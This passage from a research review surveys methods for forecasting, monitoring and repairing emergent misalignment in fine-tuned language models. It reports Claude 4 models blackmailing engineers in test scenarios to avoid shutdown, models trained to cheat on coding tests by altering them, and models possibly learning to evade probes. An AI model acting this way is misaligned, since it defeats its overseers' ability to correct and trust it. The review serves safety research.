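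These predictions beat a simple baseline that used the scores of the pre-trained model's answers. Those scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with the scores after fine-tuning, which corresponds to only about 9% of the variation. An embedding of the question's text from an unrelated model would be a harder baseline, since prompt activations also encode topic and wording.

The regression has to learn from a fine-tuned model's scores, so it could estimate results for new questions but could not predict the effects of a fine-tune before someone runs it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the original model's activations alone cannot determine the scores. If they did, each question would get nearly the same score when the same model was fine-tuned on different datasets, and it does not.

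Outputs can support predictions of this kind too. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show a trained persona on the subject of their training and on other subjects. When training could change every layer, the two rates often followed the relationship

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose earlier runs had given a = −1 and b = 0.8. A model that shows the persona in 50% of its answers on the training subject should then show it in about 16% elsewhere, and a model at 84% should show it in about 42%. The slope b depends on the method of training. For unsafe personas, it was steeper when the researchers updated only a few early layers than when they updated only a few late ones. A developer could therefore not rely on a formula fitted to one kind of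 fine-tuning when using another.

### Why a small change in weights can have wide effects

Developers may still need forecasts even if they keep updates small. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, shows mathematically why. It defines spillover as the change that fine-tuning causes in a model's outputs on prompts it was not meant to affect.

A simple hypothetical model describes each prompt with two numbers. Its output is the dot product of those numbers with two weights, and represents how strongly the model advises getting medical help. Fine-tuning has to raise the output by 1 on a single training prompt, (100, 0). The table compares two weight changes that would do this.

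| | Weight change (0.01, 0) | Weight change (0.01, −0.0133) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of weight change | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Output on training prompt (100, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| Output on prompt A (80, 60) | +0.8 | 0 |
| Output on prompt B (0, 100) | 0 | −1.33 |

Gradient descent finds the first solution because a single training example can move the weights only in the direction of its own input vector. This is the smallest weight change that fits the example, but it affects prompt A almost as much as the training prompt. A larger change can leave A unaffected, but it then affects prompt B. No weight change can fit the training prompt and leave the outputs for both A and B unchanged. A penalty on moving the weights would not help, since it would favour the smallest change, which affects A.

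In a neural network, the gradient of the output (its sensitivity to each weight) takes the place of the prompt's two numbers. Two prompts about unrelated subjects can have overlapping gradients, in which case training on one will change the output on the other.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a general version of this for models trained to minimise squared error on a few examples. If spillover is half the average squared change in output on the other prompts, then, with c as a constant,

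spillover ≥ c × (γ × r/σ)²

Here r measures how far the outputs on the training examples have to move, and σ is the most they can move per unit of weight change. The weights therefore have to move by at least about r/σ. Moving the weights by one unit in a direction available to the training examples also affects the other prompts, and the overlap γ is the smallest typical effect across those directions. In the table, r is 1 and σ is 100, so the weights have to move by 0.01. If A and B are equally common, γ is about 57, and the spillover is ½ × (57 × 0.01)², or 0.16.

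The proof requires the model to be smooth and the weights to stay close to their starting values, and the guarantee weakens as the number of training examples grows. In experiments on linear and simple non-linear models, spillover followed γ rather than the distance between inputs. Language models are far larger, and developers usually fine-tune them on thousands of examples with a different loss. The theory therefore explains how a small update can have wide effects, but not how often this happens in language models. It does suggest that forecasting spillover should involve measuring gradients as well as activations.

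Nadaf made a related measurement in Qwen2.5-14B. Each test prompt had one misaligned answer and one aligned answer, and the margin M was the log-probability of the first minus that of the second. A rise in M means that the model has moved towards the misaligned answer. Before any training, Nadaf computed the direction u of the first training step and the dot product

forecast = ∇M·u

where ∇M is the gradient of the margin. This estimates how much the first step will move M. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model for 375 steps, and the forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the later movements in M.

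This measurement at the start of training did forecast what later training would do, but it mostly identified prompts whose margins move easily under either of the two kinds of training Nadaf compared. It would also work poorly as a warning of misalignment, because a first step on ordinary, harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misalignment than a first step on insecure code (cosine similarities of 0.023 and 0.019). The forecast did not match what the models wrote, since insecure code had produced no more misaligned answers than the security-course version.

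### Early warning during training

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report that the toxic persona latent, which responds to morally questionable characters, can become more active before a model's answers look misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. One series used insecure code and the other used subtly wrong health advice. In both, the latent was clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

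The latent rose with less bad data than it took to change the model's behaviour. The experiment does not show that the latent rises first within a single training run, because each point in the comparison is a separate model that had finished training. A model trained on 5% bad data ended with a score of 0%, so a developer who saw the latent rise would not know whether it was a warning or a false alarm. The rise would still be a good reason to inspect the dataset.

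Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks, for instance by altering the tests. The resulting model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona latent was more active than in a control model. Other output tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. The latent therefore indicated a problem that the main test had missed, although the wider set of tests also found it.

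To measure timing directly, researchers have to follow individual runs. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters:

1. Before fine-tuning, find a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. To do this, compare the activations after system prompts that express the trait with those after prompts that contradict it.
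2. Every 10 training steps, run the model on 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its average activation has moved along each direction.
3. Use a random forest, a predictor that combines many decision trees, to convert the seven numbers into an estimated rate of misaligned answers. Raise an alarm if the estimate exceeds 6%.

The predictor was fitted on four datasets and tested on three others. It missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) where the measured rate exceeded 6%, or about 2%, and raised false alarms at 5 of the 251 others. When seven random directions replaced the traits, it missed 44% of the checkpoints above 6%. A predictor that used only the training loss missed 47%.

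Despite this accuracy, the predictor gave little advance warning. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero. This would be expected, since the predictor learned to estimate the current rate of misalignment. To get earlier warnings, researchers could train the predictor to estimate the rate 20 or 50 steps ahead.

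Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor to decide when to run full output tests. It takes little compute because it needs no generated text, but calibrating it took 12 fine-tuning runs for each model, with output tests at every checkpoint. The calibration also does not always transfer to other models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint before it was refitted and 16% of them afterwards. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

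Researchers can find internal signals that precede a behaviour when they know which components the behaviour depends on. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studies how models learn to continue a repeated sequence during their original training, not during fine-tuning. This ability depends on attention heads that look back at the previous token, and in three model families those heads appeared before the ability did. However, a simple baseline also predicts the timing well, because five of the model series shared a training configuration and all acquired the ability after about 2.1 billion tokens. For emergent misalignment, nobody has identified a comparable sequence of steps, and *An Emergent Mirage* reports no internal signal that consistently predicted its onset.

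### Stopping early with output tests

An early warning lets developers stop training in time, but they may not need one if output tests already find a good stopping point. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* by fine-tuning 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They also trained a control version of each model on secure code.

The researchers saved about eight checkpoints in each run of about 40 steps. At every checkpoint, the model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each, and a language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They then looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code model did not score significantly worse than its control.

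Only five of the 12 models became misaligned with at least one of the two training seeds, which gave seven misaligned runs. In these runs, the last safe checkpoint retained on average 93% of what the model learned about the training task, with more than 90% in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two. The models had learned most of the task before they became measurably misaligned. In a similar experiment with medical data, early stopping prevented the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

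The right moment to stop training varied from step 8 to step 36. For Alibaba's Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so developers cannot choose a fixed number of steps in advance. They can save checkpoints, test them all and go back to the last good one, without having to predict when to stop. This takes about 5,800 completions for each run and the same number for the control, but it does not require access to activations.

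A model that scores "not significantly worse" may still have changed, since 720 completions can miss a small or rare shift. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried adversarial prompts on the early-stopped models. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved about as well as its secure-code control, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version. The Qwen3-235B checkpoint had therefore passed the ordinary test despite already having much of the misalignment. An internal measurement might have detected this, but the adversarial prompts, which are also an output test, did detect it. Researchers could find out which works better by running a monitor like that of Nghiem and colleagues on the same checkpoints.

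### Predicting the effect of a later update

The claim that models can pass an audit and then fail after a minor update concerns the third kind of prediction. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 to create pairs of models with different training histories but matching refusal rates. One model in each pair received only safety training. The other was first trained to comply with 1,000 harmful requests, then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both complied with fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test.

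Before any further training, the researchers looked for dangerous concepts in the models' activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into likely words by estimating its effect on the model's final layer. For each activation, a language model counted how many of the top 20 words described a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on the same harmful examples and measured how much more compliance rose in the model with the harmful past than in the other. The averages in the second column are calculated from the published results for eight types of harm.

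| Model size (parameters) | Extra dangerous words in the top 20 | Extra rise in compliance after 200 harmful examples | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.072 | 6.7 points | 2.7 points |
| 4 billion | 0.106 | 12.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 7 billion | 0.066 | 4.1 points | 5.7 points |

This is good evidence that models with matching refusal rates can differ internally and react differently to the same update. It supports the possibility that one model has lost a harmful tendency while another has only learned to suppress it.

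The evidence that the internal measurement can predict the reaction is much weaker. After 200 examples, the model sizes with larger internal differences also had larger differences in behaviour, but after 1,000 examples the order was reversed. With only three sizes and three training runs for each, neither pattern means much. Harmful training also came before both the extra dangerous words and the extra compliance, so the words may only show that the model had harmful training, which the developer already knows. A better test would use many models with the same kind of training history and check whether those with more dangerous words change more. It would also compare the lens with token probabilities, which might separate the two models just as well.

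Yang and colleagues used a deliberately harmful update, but a developer is more likely to worry about a harmless one, such as training on customer-service messages. Nobody appears to have shown that a forecast made from a model's internals, and recorded before an unseen update of either kind, was more accurate than a forecast made from output tests. Barez and colleagues treat predicting future behaviour as a separate research direction, to be judged by the accuracy of its forecasts, and say it is unknown whether such prediction is robust to deceptive models.

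Training history may be the strongest alternative to internal measurements for predicting behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed material about biological threats from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still resisted learning the dangerous knowledge after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material. A developer could have predicted from training history alone that these models would resist better than models that had learned the material and then been taught to refuse.

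## Does knowing the mechanism make repairs more precise and more durable?

Developers who cannot predict a behaviour change can still repair it afterwards, or repeat the fine-tuning in a way that prevents it. A good repair removes the unwanted behaviour, leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged, and keeps working after further training.

Each test needs a comparison. A chatbot that refuses every request gives no dangerous advice, so removal means little unless researchers also measure what the model can still do. Most methods have a strength setting, and a stronger setting usually does more damage, so researchers should compare the side effects of two repairs at settings that remove about the same amount of the unwanted behaviour. A durability test needs a control model that never had the problem, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety in any model. Suppose that after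 the same harmless fine-tuning, the repaired model gives harmful answers 6% of the time and the control gives them 5% of the time. Only about one percentage point of the 6% then reflects a failure of the repair.

### Blocking directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a model's internals to control what it learns. As Drake and Eberstadt (2026) explain in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, researchers first find directions for unwanted concepts. They use either an SAE or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. During fine-tuning, they remove those directions from the activations:

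new activation = h − VVᵀh

where the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the chosen directions. After training, they switch the removal off and test the model as it is.

Training strengthens a direction only if that lowers the loss. While the method blocks a direction, moving along it cannot affect the loss, so training has to fit the examples another way. When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, the method reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

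Blocking can also remove behaviour that the training was meant to teach. When Nadaf used the same kind of projection to prevent emergent misalignment, the model's score for learning to give bad advice fell from 0.90 to zero, although Nadaf had set a limit in advance of a 5-point drop. A harmless fine-tune under the same projection kept its full score. This is limited reassurance because Nadaf measured both tasks on the same alignment scale, so anything that makes all answers safer will lower the score for bad advice and raise the score for good advice.

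A small change in the method can even reverse its effect. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice. In some runs, they steered the model away from a persona direction during training by subtracting a fixed amount of it instead of removing it entirely. The table shows the share of misaligned answers over three training runs.

| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Steering with a random direction |
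|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose the examples are easiest to fit when the activation has a value of 5 along the persona direction. If steering subtracts 4, the weights have to produce 9, and they still produce 9 when the steering stops. Projection avoids this because the later layers receive zero along that direction whatever the weights produce. A developer who knew the right direction but used subtraction instead of projection would have made the model much worse.

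### A comparison with methods that ignore internals

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared a repair based on internals with several alternatives. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on bad financial advice, then chose 20 SAE latents that control misalignment, using a steering search like the one that found OpenAI's toxic persona latent. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the start with a penalty:

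total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²

Here z is a latent's activity in the model during training, z₀ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the penalty's strength. For latents that promote misalignment by becoming weaker, the penalty applies to decreases instead.

Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general test prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times as strong reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were incoherent. The penalty applied to layer 20 of 32. Freezing the layers after it gave a better result, as misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and coherence was almost unchanged.

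Penalising the same 20 latents also worked for other training data. Across six fields, including law and car maintenance, one setting cut misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 points, and performance on the trained task fell by about 4%. Penalising random latents, or the latents that had changed most, had a partial effect or none.

Two of the alternatives did not use the model's internals. One penalised the model for making predictions that differed from the original model's. The other, inoculation prompting, added an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model would not learn to misbehave without being asked. BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than either of these or two steering methods, with a similar loss of performance on the trained task. This is the best evidence that knowing a mechanism can make a repair more precise.

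However, the training task was to give bad advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose it because it is hard to preserve bad behaviour in one field while preventing it elsewhere. Most developers would want to remove the bad advice too, and could correct the data and retrain, but the comparison did not include that option. Inoculation can also work better than it did here. When Drake and Eberstadt used it with insecure code on Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to zero, and the share of coherent code rose from 65% to 87%.

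BLOCK-EM was less successful on durability. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more passes through the same data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. Freezing the later layers did not prevent this. Copying in the original model's activations at layer 20 during text generation eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was already present at that layer. A new search found other latents there that could drive the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. Continued training had apparently restored the behaviour through latents other than the original 20 latents. This was a severe test because every extra step rewarded bad advice, and it does not show how the repair would hold up under harmless training.

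### Knowing where a behaviour sits is not enough to edit it

Another approach is to edit the finished model instead of changing its training. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that, for factual knowledge, the place where a behaviour is located is not necessarily the best place to edit. The study used causal tracing, in which researchers add noise to the words that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", so that the model can no longer recall a fact about it. They then restore the original activations at one layer at a time to see where the fact comes back.

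Hase and colleagues found that the size of a layer's tracing effect barely helps predict whether editing that layer's weights will succeed. Adding the tracing effect to a prediction based on the choice of layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in edit success. Editing five layers instead of one, to match the number of activations that tracing had restored, made little difference. This may be because tracing finds where information passes through the model, whereas an edit only has to change the final answer and can do so elsewhere.

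Nadaf's experiments suggest that the problem extends to misalignment. All three attempts to edit persona directions out of the weights after training failed. In one, Nadaf subtracted the persona component from a misaligned model's weight change, but that component made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment.

Another attempt included a useful test of whether an edit has removed a tendency or only hidden it. Nadaf edited the weights, then added increasing amounts of the persona direction to the activations until misaligned behaviour appeared. If the edit had removed the tendency, the edited model should have needed a larger amount than the unedited one, but both needed 0.15. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of what they contained lay in the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

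These failures don't rule out every edit of this kind, because all three relied on the same simple way of converting activation directions into weight directions, and the result overlapped with the real misalignment direction no more than chance would predict. Nadaf also tried restricting training in directions taken from the misaligned models' own weight changes. This reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%, and it lowered the model's score for portraying a competent villain on request from 9.31 to 3.50. An equal restriction on random directions left that score at 9.56.

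Sometimes the wanted and unwanted behaviours are in the same part of the model. Sharma and Trivedi hoped that their layer patches would remove broad misalignment but keep what the model had learned about its specialised task. In both models they tested, the two effects switched at about the same depth, so they could not separate them by choosing which layers to patch.

The training method may also determine whether a small edit can work. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models to refuse harmful requests, using three different methods. Training on written reasoning consistently produced a distinct kind of refusal computation. No method produced refusals that were spread over many components, left general ability intact and could be corrected by small edits all at once. An edit developed on one model might therefore fail on another that refuses the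 same requests.

BLOCK-EM succeeded after selecting directions by steering with them and measuring the effect, rather than by finding where the model had changed most.

### Retraining on good examples

Ordinary retraining can remove emergent misalignment quickly, without knowledge of the toxic persona latent. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on secure code after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), 120 examples, in 30 steps of four, brought the misalignment score to zero. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% after 35 steps.

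The repairs were incomplete. Every kind of misbehaviour declined on a broader set of tests, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another field mainly suppresses the spread of misalignment, while data from the same field does more to reverse the original training.

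OpenAI also gives a reason to prefer fine-tuning over steering for a precise repair. It calls steering with a single vector a "blunt instrument" that can make answers incoherent or end them abruptly, whereas fine-tuning can change behaviour more subtly.

*An Emergent Mirage* raises doubts about how fast realignment is. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the sequence with the two kinds of advice swapped. Every 25 steps, they collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had a language model judge them.

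About 40 safe examples caused a large drop in misalignment when the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and in some runs the model then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of this apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice but did not establish why length had this effect.

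A difference in length is less likely to explain OpenAI's result with secure code, because the secure and insecure programs answered the same requests. It could matter more for the health advice, which differs from code in both length and format. Repeating the experiment with matched lengths would settle this. OpenAI's published results also end with the retraining, so they do not show whether a later harmless fine-tune would bring the misalignment back.

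*An Emergent Mirage* also looked for an internal sign of the change. At each step t, the researchers compared a LoRA vector v with its values five steps earlier and later, using

cos(v₍ₜ₋₅₎ − v₍ₜ₎, v₍ₜ₊₅₎ − v₍ₜ₎)

This measure is −1 when training moves the vector in a straight line and +1 when the vector turns back completely. Earlier research had linked a sudden turn to the onset of misalignment. The researchers found a turn at about step 200 of the first phase, but behaviour did not change at that point. Later phases had many turns, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

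The paper concludes from LoRA weights and gradient size that there is only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. This counts against using those signals to time a repair, but it provides little evidence about persona latents.

### The goblin case

A repair can also use an explanation that doesn't involve the model's internals. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless but persistent example. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The creatures usually appeared in metaphors, and they became even more common with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked for the cause.

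The investigators first found that the words were concentrated in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained some of this but not why the words became more common from one model to the next.

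OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creatures higher. Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of creatures rose by almost the same proportion without them. OpenAI believes the habit spread partly because developers reused the model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

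OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and the habit returned even though that model never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit.

The recurrence shows that withdrawing a personality from one model does not repair the next one, which learns from its own rewards and data. The reward and data changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the recurrence is not evidence that they failed. The evidence for the cause is good but indirect. OpenAI did not report training one model with the reward and another without it, or how often a model trained after the full repair mentioned goblins. Filtering by word is imprecise, though the investigators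 checked for legitimate uses and found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Testing a repair on unfamiliar problems

A repair can pass the test that revealed a problem and still leave most of the problem in place, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was safety training that had consisted mostly of ordinary chat and had not covered situations where the model uses tools.

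Researchers tried to repair Claude Sonnet 4 with several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with an assistant that behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with an assistant that also explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
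| More scenarios with explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The last two datasets look equally good in the table, although one is 28 times as large. Their results differed on a separate automated assessment of a wider range of behaviour, where the model trained on ethical advice did best overall. In that dataset the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, so the training looks quite unlike the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, reached a blackmail rate near zero through training on scenarios like the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those scenarios.

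Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The same risk applies to repairs based on a model's internals. Researchers who choose latents with one set of prompts should judge the repair on another, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did.

The quality of the examples also mattered. To make the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of 1%.

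Some of the repairs lasted through further training. When the researchers trained a smaller model on documents about the constitution and examples of good behaviour, then applied reinforcement learning, the model kept its earlier gains and continued to improve. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the model less harmful. Training for an unrelated purpose, such as better coding, would be a harder test. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that they lack full mechanistic explanations for several of their results, which limits how well they can predict what the methods will do elsewhere.

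### Do internal tools survive another fine-tune?

Developers who repair or monitor a model through its internals would like to reuse the same tools on the next version. There is little evidence that they can, and most of it concerns linear probes.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models. The training prompts included pairs that shared alarming words, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to a chat model and a distilled reasoning model, both fine-tuned from the probe's base model.

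Fine-tuning had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts by 17° to 35°. Tsatsos measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random unsafe prompt a higher score than a random safe one. AUC started at about 0.9 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On new prompts from other sources, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. A probe's score is the dot product of its weight vector w and the activations h, so movement of the activations at right angles to w doesn't affect it. Part of the rotation may have come from such movement.

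Distillation changed the probes' ranking of prompts less than it changed how well the cut-off for raising an alarm worked. With the default cut-off, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the base models, and 38–68% in the distilled ones. A developer could therefore reuse the probe but would need to set a new cut-off. Tsatsos did not measure model behaviour, so the results do not show whether steering along the old direction would still work.

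*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using successive checkpoints from the model's original training. A probe trained at step 200,000 still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint, but the AUC of a probe built with LoRA fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints. So how well a probe holds up on later checkpoints depends on its design as well as on the model.

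If developers use a probe as a training signal, the model might learn to hide what the probe detects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a new probe trained afterwards could separate harmful from harmless cases about as well as in the original model. The model therefore still contained the information, but this does not show that the old probe could still detect it.

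For SAEs, the main evidence is how well they reconstruct a later model's activations. Tsatsos cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B reconstructed the chat version's activations almost as well as an SAE trained on the chat version. The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues found that transferred SAEs still worked fairly well, but the latents were active in different places. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that a repair will last. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, the SAE still reconstructed activations well after long training, but misalignment had returned through latents that the penalty did not cover.

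The evidence on steering is the most limited. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested several models with steering built into their weights, either to remove refusals or to shorten replies. Supervised fine-tuning partly restored the refusals. Replies stayed short after reinforcement learning from human feedback, averaging 59 tokens, compared with 96 for models given the same training without steering.

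The two results are hard to compare because both the behaviour and the training method differed. The control for refusals is also weak because models without steering already refused most requests (90% before supervised fine-tuning and 94% after it). The researchers take these figures as evidence that the training had reversed the steering, but the same training might have raised refusals in any model that wasn't already refusing.
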